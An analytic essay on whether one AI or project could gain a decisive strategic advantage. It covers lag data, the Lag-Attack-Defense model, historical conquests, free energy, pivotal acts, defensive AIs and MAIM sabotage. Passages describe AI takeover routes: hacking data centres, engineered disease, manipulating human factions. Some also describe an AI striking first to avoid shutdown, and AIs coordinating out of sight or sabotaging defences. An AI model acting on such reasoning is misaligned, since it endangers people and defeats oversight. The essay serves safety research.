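Bostrom estimated the usual lag from six technologies that mattered to the United States and the Soviet Union as weapons or symbols of power during the Cold War.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 |
| Launching a satellite | 1958 | 1957 | 4 |
| Launching a person into space | 1961 | 1961 | 1 |
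| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 |

The lag of 36 months for the fusion bomb fits the Soviet two-stage bomb of November 1955 rather than the simpler device of 1953.

Bostrom concluded that a lag of a few months to a few years is typical, longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. But these cases all involve the same two countries, which spent heavily on catching up and often learned from spies or published work. Lags were far longer in earlier centuries. China kept the secret of silk for over two thousand years, and Europeans learned to make porcelain more than a thousand years after the Chinese.

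Bombs and rockets also need factories, whereas a better learning algorithm may be more like a mathematical discovery. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, in the early 1970s. Academic researchers discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. A secret idea can therefore give its owner a lead of several years even when a rival could use it without building anything.

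A large lead may be easier to keep than a small one. Followers normally gain by copying the leader, but Bostrom suggests they can fall too far behind to benefit, just as racing cyclists who drop too far back lose the shelter of the riders in front. A project with an older design may be unable to use the leader's discoveries. If the leader is an AI, it also has no unhappy employees for rivals to hire or bribe.

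Even a rival that can watch the leader closely may need many months to switch to a better approach. A reader of Grace's notes on the chapter objected that a government with such good spies could copy and run the leader's code. Another reader answered that the government might be slow to accept that its own approach was worse, and that the code might not suit its computers.

The time a follower needs to catch up can differ from how far behind it is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that closes the gap partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's ideas. In one example, a follower that is six months behind needs twelve months to catch up. Halving the flow of ideas would add 2.9 months to the catch-up time, and halving the growth of the follower's own research capacity would add 1.3 months.

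Bostrom also considers the shape of the takeoff. Suppose that an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, then only three more to become a strong superintelligence. If a rival starts six months later, the two takeoffs overlap for six months, but the leader finishes three months before the rival starts doing most of its own improvement. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

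*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) gives several reasons why a lead may not be decisive. Growth may slow later, which would narrow the gap again. A superintelligence may also fail to dominate the world, just as the United States, when it alone had nuclear weapons, did not dominate the Soviet Union. Even an AI that can break into a rival's computers needs time to take full control of them.

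### A race between attack and defence

*The Polarity Problem*, a 2023 draft paper by the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, includes the time needed for an attack in a formal model. They study this because they think several superintelligences would probably be safer for people than one. In their Lag-Attack-Defense model, two AIs seek power. The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the laggard builds a defence as soon as it can. An attack permanently disables a rival that has no defence yet, but always fails against a rival that has one.

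The model uses four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time runs from an AI's creation until it is acting freely and is able to start an attack or a defence.
- Lag is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the laggard's.
- Attack time is how long an AI then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long it needs to plan and complete a defence.

The leader can strike once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. The laggard is safe once the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time have passed. If takeoff takes equally long for both AIs, it cancels out, and the leader wins when:

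attack time < lag + defence time

| Attack time | Defence time | Lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5 days | 90 days | Unipolar: the attack comes 85 days before the defence is ready |
| 30 days | 10 days | 2 days | Multipolar: the defence is ready 18 days before the attack |

The leader always wins if either the lag or the time needed to defend is longer than the time needed to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months but expects attack and defence to take only days. With the probabilities they choose for this example, which nobody has measured, the leader has at least a 92 percent chance of winning.

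Attack may well be quicker than defence, judging by research on computer security. Suppose a system has 100 equally obvious flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have time to find one. There is a 99 percent chance that they find different flaws, in which case the attack works. But a defender with enough time to find and repair all 100 leaves the attacker nothing to use. Engineers could therefore help whoever later falls behind by repairing their software in advance.

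Scarce resources can also change the outcome. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the laggard starts 51 days behind the leader. The leader wins by one day, because the defence is not ready until day 101. If a shortage of chips makes both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days but the laggard is safe after 126.

Neither the length nor the shape of the takeoff appears in the inequality, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue, against Bostrom, that a takeoff that speeds up near the end gives the leader no extra advantage. But this follows only because the model treats any completed defence as perfect, whoever built it. In Bostrom's example, the leader is already a strong superintelligence while its rival is still below the point of rapid self-improvement. A defence designed by the weaker AI might not last long, and the stronger AI might need much less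 time to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff could matter if the chance of winning depended on relative strength, which seems more realistic.

Takeoff may also take longer for one AI than for the other. If the attack time is 30 days, the defence time is 10 and the lag is 15, the lagging AI has its defence ready after 25 days and survives with five days to spare. If its makers spend ten extra days making it safe, its defence is ready five days too late and it loses.

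### When the AIs can choose

In later versions of the model, the AIs decide whether to attack by comparing what they could gain with what they could lose. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It attacks only if its chance of winning is above 60 percent. If failure would leave it only slightly worse off than peace, at a value of 55, a chance of just over 11 percent is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making failure more damaging to the attacker, for example by having AIs depend on trade with each other. They also suggest giving AIs goals that they could achieve almost as well with a share of power as with total control.

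The laggard may also attack. It can win only if its attack time plus the lag is shorter than the leader's defence time, and only if the leader has not already struck. Suppose an attack takes 10 days to prepare, a defence takes 90, and the laggard is 20 days behind. If the leader builds a defence, the laggard can strike on day 30, 60 days before the defence is ready. The leader could instead have struck on day 10. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack in most such cases, because they think a failed attack would leave it about as well off as a successful defence. They expect the laggard to defend, because preparing an attack would leave it exposed if the leader struck first.

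An AI that does not know whether it is ahead has more reason to be careful, because its attack is less likely to work and an older AI it knows nothing about may already be preparing to strike. Secrecy between laboratories could therefore make attacks less likely, although secrecy can also help the leader stay ahead.

With more than two AIs, the leader has to defeat all of its rivals. If it has a 90 percent chance against each of five rivals, and these chances are independent, its chance of beating them all is only 59 percent. But if the five rivals run similar software, the same flaw may let the leader into all of them, so being numerous protects the rivals much better if they differ in design.

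The model also assumes that the AIs interact only once and cannot bargain. War is wasteful, so two rivals could usually do better by agreeing on the likely result without fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein follow the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that bargaining can fail when the parties hide their strength or cannot trust each other to keep a promise. For example, a laggard that handed over half its computers might only make the leader's next attack easier. If AIs could make promises they were unable to break, this lack of trust would no longer be a reason to fight.

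The model does not include people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that a conflict between AI and humanity would be more like a conventional war, in which no single attack or defence decides the outcome. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how such a conflict might start before any AI was superintelligent. People might fear that an AI was about to gain the upper hand, while the AI expected them to shut it down. Each side could then have a reason to strike first, even if both would have preferred to cooperate.

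### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for just over four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test on 29 August 1949. It did not take over the world in that time. Either its advantage was not decisive, or it was decisive and the United States did not use that advantage to take over.

The size of the American arsenal supports the view that the advantage was not decisive. The table gives the Department of Energy's official figures, from *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*, and the higher figures Gartner compiled in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, part of a standard collection of American historical statistics.

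| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, Gartner's count | Total explosive power in megatons, official count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |

The Americans had few atomic bombs until 1948. Each was about as powerful as the ones dropped on Japan, and slow bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet fighters and anti-aircraft guns.

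American war plans called for more than this arsenal could deliver. The Trojan plan of December 1948 required 133 atomic bombs for 70 Soviet cities, when the official stockpile was 50. In May 1949, a military committee under Air Force general Hubert Harmon estimated that such an attack would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, or the bombing to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. A reader of Grace's notes made the similar point that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

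Some people at the time nevertheless thought the advantage was large enough to use. Bostrom names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike. Several senior officers called for a preventive war, but according to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, objected to how many people such a war would kill, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

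Bostrom describes how the United States might have used its monopoly to take control. It would have built bombs as fast as it could, then threatened to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme, and carried out the threat if necessary. The weakness of the early arsenal is only a partial objection to this scenario, because it resulted partly from American choices. By the official count, the country built four bombs in 1947, 123 in 1949 and 264 in 1950. Technical problems held back production in the early years, but a government determined to rule the world would have tried much harder to solve them.

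The opportunity also did not end with the Soviet test, because a country that has exploded one bomb does not yet have a force that can survive an attack and strike back. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the lag was 49 months, and the Soviet Union needed several more years to build a defence. By 1952, the United States had 841 weapons, while the Soviet Union still had few ways of reaching American cities. If the United States ever had a decisive advantage, it was probably in the first years after the monopoly rather than during it.

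American leaders also did not know how long their monopoly would last. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, describes how scientists, generals and politicians all failed to predict when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, thought it might take twenty years. As late as July 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date. A leader that overestimates its lead may see no need to hurry and may lose the opportunity before deciding what to do.

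The United States tried to turn its monopoly into lasting international control. The Baruch Plan, which it presented in June 1946, would have put uranium mining and nuclear technology everywhere under the control of a United Nations agency. The United States would have given up its own bombs, and no great power could have vetoed the punishment of a country that broke the rules. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted. A large military lead may therefore not be enough to win agreement, even on terms that require the leader to give up its weapons.

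Unlike the United States in 1945, later leaders may face rivals that already have nuclear weapons. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that a DSA must now defeat nuclear deterrence. The attacker could destroy the other side's weapons before they are launched, kill the people who would order their use, or protect itself well enough to survive. Rendall and colleagues report the fear that a superintelligence might find every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or build an impenetrable missile defence. They also report Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such schemes, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. A submarine commander can make the AI's task harder by moving, even without knowing how the AI works.

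### Which restraints would bind an AI

An AI that gained a decisive strategic advantage might not hold back as the Americans did. It might not share people's dislike of risking everything on a gamble, and Bostrom considers several other human restraints.

People refuse to do some things whatever the gain, and often act as their role requires instead of trying to get the most out of every situation. An AI need not have such limits, though its training might give it some. This is one reason the difference Byrnes sees between learning from human writing and learning from reward matters so much.

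Uncertainty also makes people cautious. Revolutions seldom turn out as their leaders promised, and a plan to take over the world has no precedent. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to predict the outcome better than people could. That is plausible if its opponents are people. But if they include AIs nearly as capable as itself, whose defences it cannot inspect, its predictions may be no more reliable than an American president's guess about when the Soviet Union would have the bomb.

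Human conspirators also have to worry about each other. Bostrom imagines a hundred people, sixty of whom could seize power from the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty could then turn on the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could turn on the remaining fifteen. Each member of the original hundred therefore has a reason to defend the existing rules. A single AI does not face this risk, but many copies might if they did not share a goal.

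The last restraint is the destruction that conquest causes. Nuclear conquest would have killed millions of people and ruined much of what the conqueror gained. With a big enough technological lead, a country might avoid almost all of this destruction. Bostrom imagines a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or persuade their citizens to give up their weapons. Eisenhower's objection would not apply to such a plan. It also would not stop an AI that was indifferent to human deaths, though such an AI would still have reason to spare the power stations and chip factories it needed.

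An AI might also have reasons to act quickly that the United States lacked. In 1946, the American government could expect to survive whether or not it attacked anybody, but an AI's makers may retrain it, shut it down or replace it within months. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds that anyone with close competitors has a reason to use the first workable plan for domination instead of waiting for a better one.

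American restraint is therefore weak evidence that an AI would hold back. The practical difficulties of 1945 are more relevant, because an AI would also have to build enough weapons, judge correctly when it had enough, and get them past its enemies' defences.

### Small forces that took over large societies

Some leaders have made conquests with a much smaller share of the world's resources than the United States had in 1945. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo drew on three cases from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, seized several of the main ports of the Indian Ocean with a small fleet.

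Kokotajlo argued that these men had better weapons and more experience of certain kinds of war and diplomacy, but that their advantage was not enormous. They also knew little about the places they attacked and quarrelled among themselves. If they could win, an AI might not need to be vastly superior to everybody else to take over.

The obvious objection is that disease helped the Spaniards win. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its population, including the emperor who had driven the Spaniards out. An epidemic had probably killed an Inca emperor before Pizarro's conquest, and his sons then fought a civil war over the succession. The Spaniards planned neither the epidemics nor the civil war. After readers raised this objection, Kokotajlo limited the lesson to times of chaos and disruption. Albuquerque had no comparable help from disease, but he took ports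 and fortresses rather than large inland empires, so his case supports a weaker conclusion. An AI might not have to wait for an epidemic, since it could try to create one.

The other objection is that the Spaniards had local allies. A commenter on Grace's notes pointed out that far more than a few hundred people fought on their side, because subject peoples and other enemies of the ruling empires joined them. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have human help too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions in which the AI advised one side or manipulated several, and ended up in charge.

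This is a good answer to the claim that a small force cannot win without its own army, but it also weakens the examples as evidence that better technology is enough to win. Cortés needed tens of thousands of allies, who joined him because they already shared a powerful enemy and expected to gain from victory. An AI would need similar divisions to exploit, and people today can learn from what happened in Mexico to be wary of strangers who offer help.

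These cases are also famous because the invaders won. In 1528, the Spanish conquistador Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men. Only four members of the expedition are known to have survived. An estimate of how often a small force succeeds would have to include such failures. The conquests show that a small, better-equipped group can take over a much larger society, but not that it is likely to.

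### Why a smooth takeoff might be enough

Bostrom's comparison of takeoff and lag seems to make a DSA unlikely if progress is smooth. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that it could happen anyway. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's description of the future as the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but still put the chance that one project or AI could gain a DSA at 30 percent or more.

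Kokotajlo began with a thought experiment about armies from different years. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about as large an advantage over the entire world of 1910 as a chess player has over an opponent rated 400 points lower, a matchup the stronger player wins about 90 percent of the time. At sea, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within ten years. He concluded that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier.

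Thirty years of progress at the old pace would take three years if progress became 10 times as fast, and less than four months if it became 100 times as fast. A fixed lag therefore becomes more dangerous as progress speeds up, even if no project makes a sudden jump. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the leader would need less time for a successful attack because the same lag would put its technology further ahead.

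In Kokotajlo's own example, a leading project's lead shrinks from a year to six months because of spies, leaks and sales. He says those six months would be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, they would be like only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be 60 times as fast for a six-month lead to match the 30 years in his comparison.

One objection is that no project can get so far ahead unless it innovates faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answers with a simple model in which every project can use all published discoveries as well as its own secret ones. To lead, a project then needs only more secret discoveries than any single rival has. Suppose that the leader makes 12 discoveries a year, nine rivals make 10 each, and every project publishes half of its own. After a year, the leader has made only 12 of the 102 discoveries,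 but it can use 57 of them, while each rival can use 56.

Such a lead can also be small. In the example, a rival gaining 56 discoveries a year would need less than a week to match the leader's total. If nobody published anything, the leader would have 12 discoveries to each rival's 10, a lead of about two and a half months. The argument therefore works best if the leading projects stop publishing, or if each discovery helps them make the next one faster, and Kokotajlo expects both.

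Kokotajlo also has to explain why the leading project's technology would not spread to its rivals. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but people smuggled out plans and skills. Kokotajlo thinks a single AI project is much easier to guard than a whole economy. He also doubts that spies would become 10 to 100 times as fast merely because research did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. He does not expect a project to have to sell its best technology early, since investors or a government could support it for years. He noted in 2019 that DeepMind was losing something like a billion dollars a year.

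The comparison with old armies leaves out how long it takes to build things. Germany's advantage over the world of 1910 included tanks, aircraft, factories and millions of trained soldiers, as well as its engineers' knowledge. An AI project could be 30 years ahead in knowledge without having built any weapons. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists several reasons for delay, including physical experiments, large energy needs, and the difficulty of fitting a new weapon into existing forces. If AI speeds up research a hundredfold but construction only threefold, a six-month research lead gives the leader about 18 months of extra construction at today's pace. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore more convincing for weapons that need little manufacturing, such as software or disease, than for fleets of drones.

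Christiano doubted that a small group could get far enough ahead. In a contribution to Grace's notes, he estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Even that would give it the equivalent of $10 trillion a year, a modest fraction of world output. A team with a larger budget would need a much smaller rise. OpenBrain, the company in *AI 2027*, spends $40 billion a year on computing, so it would reach the equivalent of $10 trillion with a 250-fold rise.

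One reader replied that a project would not have to outproduce the world if it could steal what others produced or overcome the armed forces that might stop it. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to war. He thought a dominant company was more likely to have its property seized by governments than to get away with robbing everyone else.

Other countries or companies could also join forces against the leader. Kokotajlo thinks they would find it harder to share AI research than to restrict trade, because research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. If they succeeded, he adds, their coalition would be another project that might gain a DSA. But a coalition might stop the leader without matching its research. The leader would still need chips, electricity and machinery, and its rivals could refuse to sell these or could destroy its data centres.

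## Trying to keep any AI from a decisive advantage

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) puts everyone at the mercy of whoever holds it, so several writers have looked for ways to stop any AI from getting one. People could strengthen the world's defences in advance, use trustworthy AIs to hold back dangerous ones, or threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Byrnes would like one of these plans to work, but he expects them all to fail.

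### Free energy

Byrnes's argument is about "free energy", a term he takes from Yudkowsky and Christiano for opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet used or guarded. These include businesses nobody has started, computers with weak security, chips that are still cheap to rent, and people whom nobody has yet manipulated or warned against manipulation. Free energy shrinks when somebody uses or guards one of these opportunities. For example, once other companies have bid up the price of chips, a newcomer can no longer rent many.

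How much free energy there is depends on who is looking for it. A bank that no human burglar can enter may have a dozen ways in for an AI that can read all of its software in an hour. Weaker AIs can use up only the opportunities they can recognise. Byrnes imagines AIs of modest ability running on chips all over the world for five years. When an AI equal to a million very fast von Neumanns then arrives, it sees many opportunities that they missed. It can outbid them, break into their computers, or invent technology they never thought of.

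Byrnes thinks that more intermediate steps would not change this much. Even if a few years of genius-level AI came between the modest AIs and the superintelligence, he thinks at least one of the steps would release enough free energy to let the first AI that reached it overpower everything that came before. He says the same about five steps. He compares the total free energy to a pile of gunpowder the size of Mount Everest that is certain to burn within months, and doubts that anyone could make it burn slowly.

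To calculate how many steps a gradual rise would need, suppose AI's ability grows a millionfold over two years, in steps of equal size.

| Number of steps | Gain at each step | Time between steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000-fold | 1 year |
| 5 | 16-fold | 5 months |
| 20 | 2-fold | 5 weeks |
| 145 | 10 percent | 5 days |

Byrnes's examples resemble the first two rows. Christiano's view of takeoff is closer to the last row, where each new AI can do only slightly more than the one before. Even in that row, defenders have just five days to adapt to each new level. A project one month behind the leader has a little over half the leader's ability, and a project three months behind has less than a fifth. If the same rise took twenty years, the project three months behind would have 84 percent. The number of steps therefore matters less than how fast the whole rise happens relative to the gap between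 competitors and the time it takes to install new defences.

Byrnes's conclusion depends mostly on this speed. He expects the rise to take two years at most because he expects a new, brain-like kind of AI that is easy to improve. If superintelligence comes from large language models instead, AI may improve in smaller steps with more time between them. He also assumes that greater ability quickly turns into power, although a finished defence may hold against a stronger attacker, as it does in the Lag-Attack-Defense model. One of his readers suggested that a world full of AIs that hack and deceive moderately well would be a mess, but would have fewer weaknesses left for a stronger AI to exploit. This seems right where the same repair stops both weak and strong attackers, but such repairs do not help against an attack that nobody has thought of.

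Byrnes also considers a ban on secret AI development. If everyone had to publish their methods, many groups could build the new AI at about the same time, and perhaps none would get far ahead. He thinks such a ban would be impossible to enforce on small groups, and that publication would make the jump in AI capability even sharper because everybody could use every improvement at once. He also expects a small head start to grow, because the first AI to steal some chips can use them to steal more.

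An AI might also remove the free energy. It could break into every data centre on Earth, repair the security or destroy the chips, and then delete itself, leaving nobody ruling the world. But an AI that could do this could also have chosen to rule, so it would have had a decisive strategic advantage, and everyone's safety would have depended on its choice. Byrnes makes the same point about an AI that gathers power and hands it to a human institution.

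A reader replied that with a single AI, only one AI has to go right. If a hundred AIs each had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them did would be only 37 percent. This is a good argument for building one AI carefully rather than a hundred that could each destroy the world, but it does not apply if no AI could destroy the world alone.

### Keeping each AI weaker than the rest of the world

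The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) argues in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever in a position to kill everyone and take over. Safety would then not depend on any one system's motives. People would have to spread power widely, including the power that comes from AI, and keep improving their defences. Carlsmith accepts that this could be very hard if one AI started far ahead or could copy and improve itself quickly.

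Carlsmith also sees that keeping any single AI from a decisive advantage could create a different danger. People might need superintelligent defenders to stop a superintelligent hacker, and another AI to supervise one they could not understand. Even if none of these AIs could take over alone, all of them together could, which Carlsmith calls a "coordination DSA". People could make this less likely by relying on tools that have no goals of their own, or by denying AIs private ways to communicate.

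Even AIs that cannot communicate might act at about the same time. A war could give many of them a good opportunity at once, or one AI's open revolt could encourage others to join in. Carlsmith thinks people would cope better if the revolts were further apart. If two AIs escaped six months apart, people might contain the first before they had to deal with the second.

### Letting trustworthy AIs go first

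Yudkowsky has long argued that the first people to build a powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", one action that would stop everyone else from building a deadly one. His usual example is an AI that makes tiny self-copying machines and uses them to melt all the graphics chips that modern AI runs on. He chose this example to show how drastic the act would have to be, and he doubts that any sufficient act would be politically acceptable.

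Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls this idea misguided. A laboratory that could destroy everyone's chips could also dictate a new world order, so governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. The plan also requires building an extremely dangerous AI to prevent extremely dangerous AI. He thinks ordinary political work has a better chance, and that Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly governments would respond to an attempted takeover.

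In Christiano's alternative, trustworthy AIs would reduce the danger in several ways, so no single act would have to save the world. They would help with safety research, show people convincingly how dangerous other AIs could be, and leave a hostile AI few easy ways to grow. For example, they might start the profitable businesses, rent the spare chips and repair the insecure computers before a hostile AI could exploit them.

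Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argued that even very capable good AIs could fail to stop dangerous ones. People might not trust the good AIs enough, the AIs might have too few resources, and attack might be easier than defence. A commenter on Christiano's essay gave examples. A government might refuse to let even a loyal AI secure its nuclear weapons. People might reject a defence that released machines into the wild and crossed national borders. And an AI with decent goals would have no use for some sources of free energy, such as the oxygen in the atmosphere, so it could protect people only by stopping others from removing the oxygen, which might be much harder than removing it.

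Some of these objections are stronger than others. Trustworthy AIs could use up most commercial opportunities just by competing, because businesses already want to make money and fix their software. To protect against biological weapons or nanotechnology, the AIs would have to build defences that people might not want to pay for or allow, so Christiano's plan would leave the most dangerous free energy until last.

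Byrnes also objects that there would be no earlier generation of trustworthy brain-like AIs, because he expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone has put brain-like AI to work. If the developers told the world how their superintelligence worked, others would rush to build it too, but if they kept it secret, the world could not prepare.

### Whether defences would keep up

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the most detailed case for defence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that the *AI 2027* scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay much the same. Even in the scenario's worst ending, people can expect cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet in mid-2030 the AI secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases, sets them off with a chemical spray, and uses drones to kill the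 few survivors.

Buterin thinks such a clean victory is unlikely. Better ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne disease to a quarter. Tests that let people learn within hours that they were infected could cut it to a third of that, and stronger immune systems could reduce it by another third. Together these measures would cut the spread 18-fold. A person with measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so each case would then lead to at most one more and outbreaks would die out. But Buterin's low estimate is a tenfold reduction, which would not stop measles, and an engineered disease might spread even faster. He also wants sensors that detect unknown viruses in the environment, which would make it much harder to infect the whole world secretly.

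These defences need not be perfect. An AI that already has a powerful position could lose it if its attack only partly worked, so a good chance of partial failure might deter it. But Buterin's argument has three conditions: local authorities, rather than the leading AI, must control physical security; the AI must not be able to disable everyone's defences by hacking; and it must not persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves.

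Buterin is optimistic about defending against hacking because developers can look for flaws before they release a program. At first, an attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would have a great advantage. If everyone had one, developers could find and repair the flaws first, or prove mathematically that the most important code had none. *AI 2027* imagines a hundred million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If so many could not produce secure code for the systems that keep people alive, Buterin says, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario assumes. He would counter persuasion in a similar way, by giving each person an AI almost as clever as the persuader to point out its tricks.

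Kokotajlo (2025), *AI 2027*'s main author, agreed with much of this in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, but pointed out that nobody in the scenario has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The researcher Abram Demski added in the same discussion that all the best AIs are on the same side, so they could fail to build whichever defence would stop them, or build it badly. Davidson suggested that a company could check for this by asking its AI for the fifty most promising defences, asking human experts for fifty more, and becoming suspicious if the AI missed a very good one. Kokotajlo doubted that a company's staff would ever agree that such an omission proved bad intentions.

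They also disagreed about how close to the leader a friendly AI would have to be. Kokotajlo feared a friendly AI six months behind would lose, and would feel more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. But he expected making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thought six months might be fine, because an AI would need years to build the factories and machines for a takeover.

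Yudkowsky objected more generally to the hope that defensive AI would naturally stay ahead. If it did, he asked, why had nobody already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots had encouraged?

Buterin shows that *AI 2027* makes its final attack look too easy, provided the second-best AI is nearly as good as the best and works for people. His argument is weaker against Byrnes, who expects the first superintelligence to appear while every other AI is far behind.

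### Sabotage as a deterrent

Governments could try to prevent a decisive strategic advantage by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim could destroy the attacker in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

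They argue that a state would be in danger whether its rival kept control of a superintelligence or lost it, so it would disable the rival's project before the project could finish. The rival would know this and would not try to build one. Sabotage could take increasingly severe forms:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and break into their phones.
2. Hackers secretly make chips fail more often, or insiders corrupt the training data.
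3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Armed forces destroy these buildings.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think protecting a data centre by building it underground would be impractical. It might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would also be hard to cool and harder to expand. A rival could still sabotage it during construction, recruit someone inside, or threaten something else the owner valued.

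They believe this standoff already exists, but that governments must work to keep it stable. Each government should make clear what would provoke it and how it would respond, and should put large data centres far from cities. Inspections could show that a data centre was only serving customers. An AI might carry out the inspection and report, without revealing any secrets, whether the owner was obeying the rules.

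Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. A state that relies on MAIM has to act earlier, on evidence that a research project is about to become dangerous. In *AI 2027*, the critical steps take only a few months, and much of the evidence would be inside a company's computers. A government could therefore bomb a harmless data centre, or wait for proof and act too late.

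*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes two ways the threat might fail. A state could keep its superintelligence secret until it had a decisive strategic advantage. Or other governments could discover the project but accept small concessions because they underestimated the danger. Foreign governments took two years to carry out inspections after a defector revealed the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme. With superintelligence, a delay of a few months might be enough for a state to gain a decisive advantage. The essay gives a 58 percent chance of catastrophe, a 25 percent chance that several powers survive without any of them dominating, and a 17 percent chance that one nation dominates. These are personal guesses, and they assume that an attempt at dominance would end in catastrophe three times out of four.

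Sabotage also usually delays a project without ending it. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium. A delay helps if governments use it to reach an agreement. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

### A race that defeats itself

The danger that rivals will strike first is also a reason not to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the two assumptions behind a race also make racing extremely dangerous. They accept for the sake of argument that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive.

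One danger is war, because China might attack American data centres and chip factories if it believed that the United States was about to make Chinese nuclear weapons useless. The United States could avoid an attack if China did not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. It could try to hide its progress, but Katzke and Futerman think such a large project would be too visible. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither country could use any of its lead to work on safety. If China could steal the American work, it would have less reason to attack, but the United States would gain no lasting lead.

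Even without a war, the winner might lose control of its AI. An AI gains a decisive advantage only if it improves too quickly for any rival to keep up, and that speed leaves its makers little time to test it. An AI that can overpower foreign armies can also overpower its owner's government. Amadori and colleagues mention that one engineer could hide a backdoor in the system and use it to stage a sudden coup.

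Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. The table shows one state's payoffs in their example.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The state races | 2 | 1 |

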